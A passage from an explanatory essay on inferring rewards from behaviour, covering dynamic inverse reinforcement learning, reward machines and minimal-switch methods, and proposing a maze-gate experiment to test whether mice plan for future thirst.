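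Goals can also change gradually. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow's 2022 paper, *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, describes an animal's reward as a blend of several goals whose proportions change over time. Under this description, an animal could gradually become thirstier without ever switching from one goal to another. The paper found much the same drives in the maze as the two later methods.

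### One reward with a memory

A *reward machine* precisely specifies a single reward that depends on the past. It has a few nodes, rules for moving between them when certain events happen, and a reward for each event at each node. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) gives the example of an agent that must bring coffee to an office without bumping into the decorations. The agent starts at a "no coffee" node and moves to a "has coffee" node when it reaches the coffee machine. Arriving at the office earns nothing at the first node and 1 at the second.

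An observer could say that this agent wants first to be at the coffee machine and then at the office, or equally that it has wanted coffee in the office all along. The nodes are its memory states, like the diner's count of recent curries. Topper and colleagues inferred machines of this kind from behaviour alone, though they assumed they knew the number of nodes and the possible rewards. An agent that followed the inferred machine earned 0.68 per run on average, compared with 0.55 for the somewhat erratic expert it had learned from.

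A reward machine for a thirsty mouse could have one node for when the port is ready and others for the seconds until it refills. Drinking would earn a reward only at the first node, and seeing somewhere new would earn a small reward at any node. A mouse with this reward would run to the port, leave, wander and return. In the recordings, PRISM could label the same behaviour as three goals. But on many of their late runs, the real mice reached the port before it had refilled, so if they remembered the delay, they timed it poorly.

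### Counting switches and counting nodes

The shorter description seemed better for the agents with locks in the werewolf section. Overlapping teams at the University of Michigan have made this idea precise for rewards in two lines of work.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay look for the smallest number of switches in reward that can explain an agent's behaviour. The problem needs some such rule to have a useful answer, because infinitely many changing rewards fit any behaviour. Their method works backwards from the end of the record, extending each stretch for as long as one constant reward can explain it before starting a new one. They prove that this always gives the fewest possible switches and that a computer can do it quickly. An agent with a constant reward may also act differently when it has little time left, so a change in behaviour doesn't always count as a switch.

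The other line of work looks for the smallest reward machine. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) starts from the principle that if an agent in the same place acts differently after two different histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. A computer collects such pairs and looks for a machine in which the two histories in each pair lead to different nodes. The paper also proves that if the environment has S places and the machine has at most n nodes, histories longer than S × n² steps add no further restriction. For the mouse maze and three nodes, this is 127 × 9 = 1,143 steps, more than twice the length of the stretches that PRISM used. The theorem also assumes that the observer knows how the agent would act after every history up to that length, and no observer has this information about a mouse.

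A reward machine can describe repeated behaviour more briefly than a list of changing rewards can. A mouse that drank every time the port refilled would get about 280 drops in seven hours. The list would need more than 500 switches to describe this, while the machine could keep returning to the same few nodes. For a believer who loses her faith once, the two descriptions are about equally short, since the list needs one switch and the machine needs two nodes. Comparing their lengths is therefore least informative for one-time changes like hers, which are the kind people find most interesting.

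It doesn't settle the case of the mice either. SWIRL and PRISM also avoid a long list, because each has one fixed rule for moving between three goals. Such a rule closely resembles a machine with three nodes, but the two kinds of agent differ in how they plan.

### Preparing for the next thirst

PRISM computes how a mouse with a given goal would behave from that goal's rewards alone, as though the goal would last for ever. In the model, an exploring mouse therefore plans without considering that it will soon want water. An agent with a reward machine plans over places and the machine's nodes together, so it accounts for how far it will have to walk when the port is ready again.

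Suppose a mouse at the central junction can explore either of two equally interesting dead ends, each 6 steps away. One is 2 steps from the water port and the other is 12. A drink is worth 10, the port will be ready by the time the mouse arrives, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 3 percent, the rate Sheng and colleagues use. If the mouse first explores the dead end nearer the port, it drinks after 8 steps, and the drink is worth 7.8 now. If it first explores the farther one, it drinks after 18 steps, and the drink is worth 5.8 now. By the formula for noisy choice, a mouse with one remembered reward goes to the dead end nearer the port 89 percent of the time, while PRISM's exploring mouse goes there 50 percent of the time.

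A recording of mice choosing the nearer dead end would not be enough, because PRISM could infer that exploring is more rewarding near the port. The experimenter would have to change the maze. If the port were moved to the other side and the mice found out, a planner would start exploring on that side. A mouse with a separate, fixed goal of exploring would keep exploring the same places, though it would run to the new port when it wanted a drink.

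A sharper test would use a gate, which is a version of the lock on the light switch. A mouse would drink until it stopped by itself, so that it wasn't still thirsty. It would then choose between two passages to equally unfamiliar parts of the maze, one of which has a gate that shuts behind the mouse and keeps it from the water port for an hour. A mouse that plans as if it will explore for ever has no reason to avoid the gate. A mouse that foresees its thirst, but at present cares only about exploring, might even prefer the gate, because it would stop its later self from breaking off to drink. Only a mouse that already cares about its next drink has a reason to choose the passage without the gate.

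The mice would have to understand the gate without having been thirsty behind it, since a few bad experiences could teach any animal to avoid a passage. This may be possible, because in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026), mice learned their way around a three-dimensional maze that the experimenters could rearrange. The researchers' models suggest that much of the learning happened before the first reward, as the animals built up a picture of the maze. Experimenters could therefore let mice explore the gate while they had free water, and count only their first choices after that. A second group that always had water would show whether mice dislike gates in general.

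Simulated agents could provide an easier first check. The agent in *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) moves through a similar maze with a water port. At each step of exploration, it has a fixed chance of switching to searching for water. After drinking, it must explore for at least seven steps. It never prepares for its next drink, so it should ignore the gate, whereas a simulated agent with a reward machine should avoid it. Running PRISM on ordinary recordings of both agents, without any gate, would show whether it can tell them apart.

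If real mice avoided the gate on their first try, it would be hard to argue that they care only about their current goal. It would be less informative if they ignored the gate, because they might have separate goals, or they might have one lasting goal but fail to foresee that they will be thirsty in an hour.
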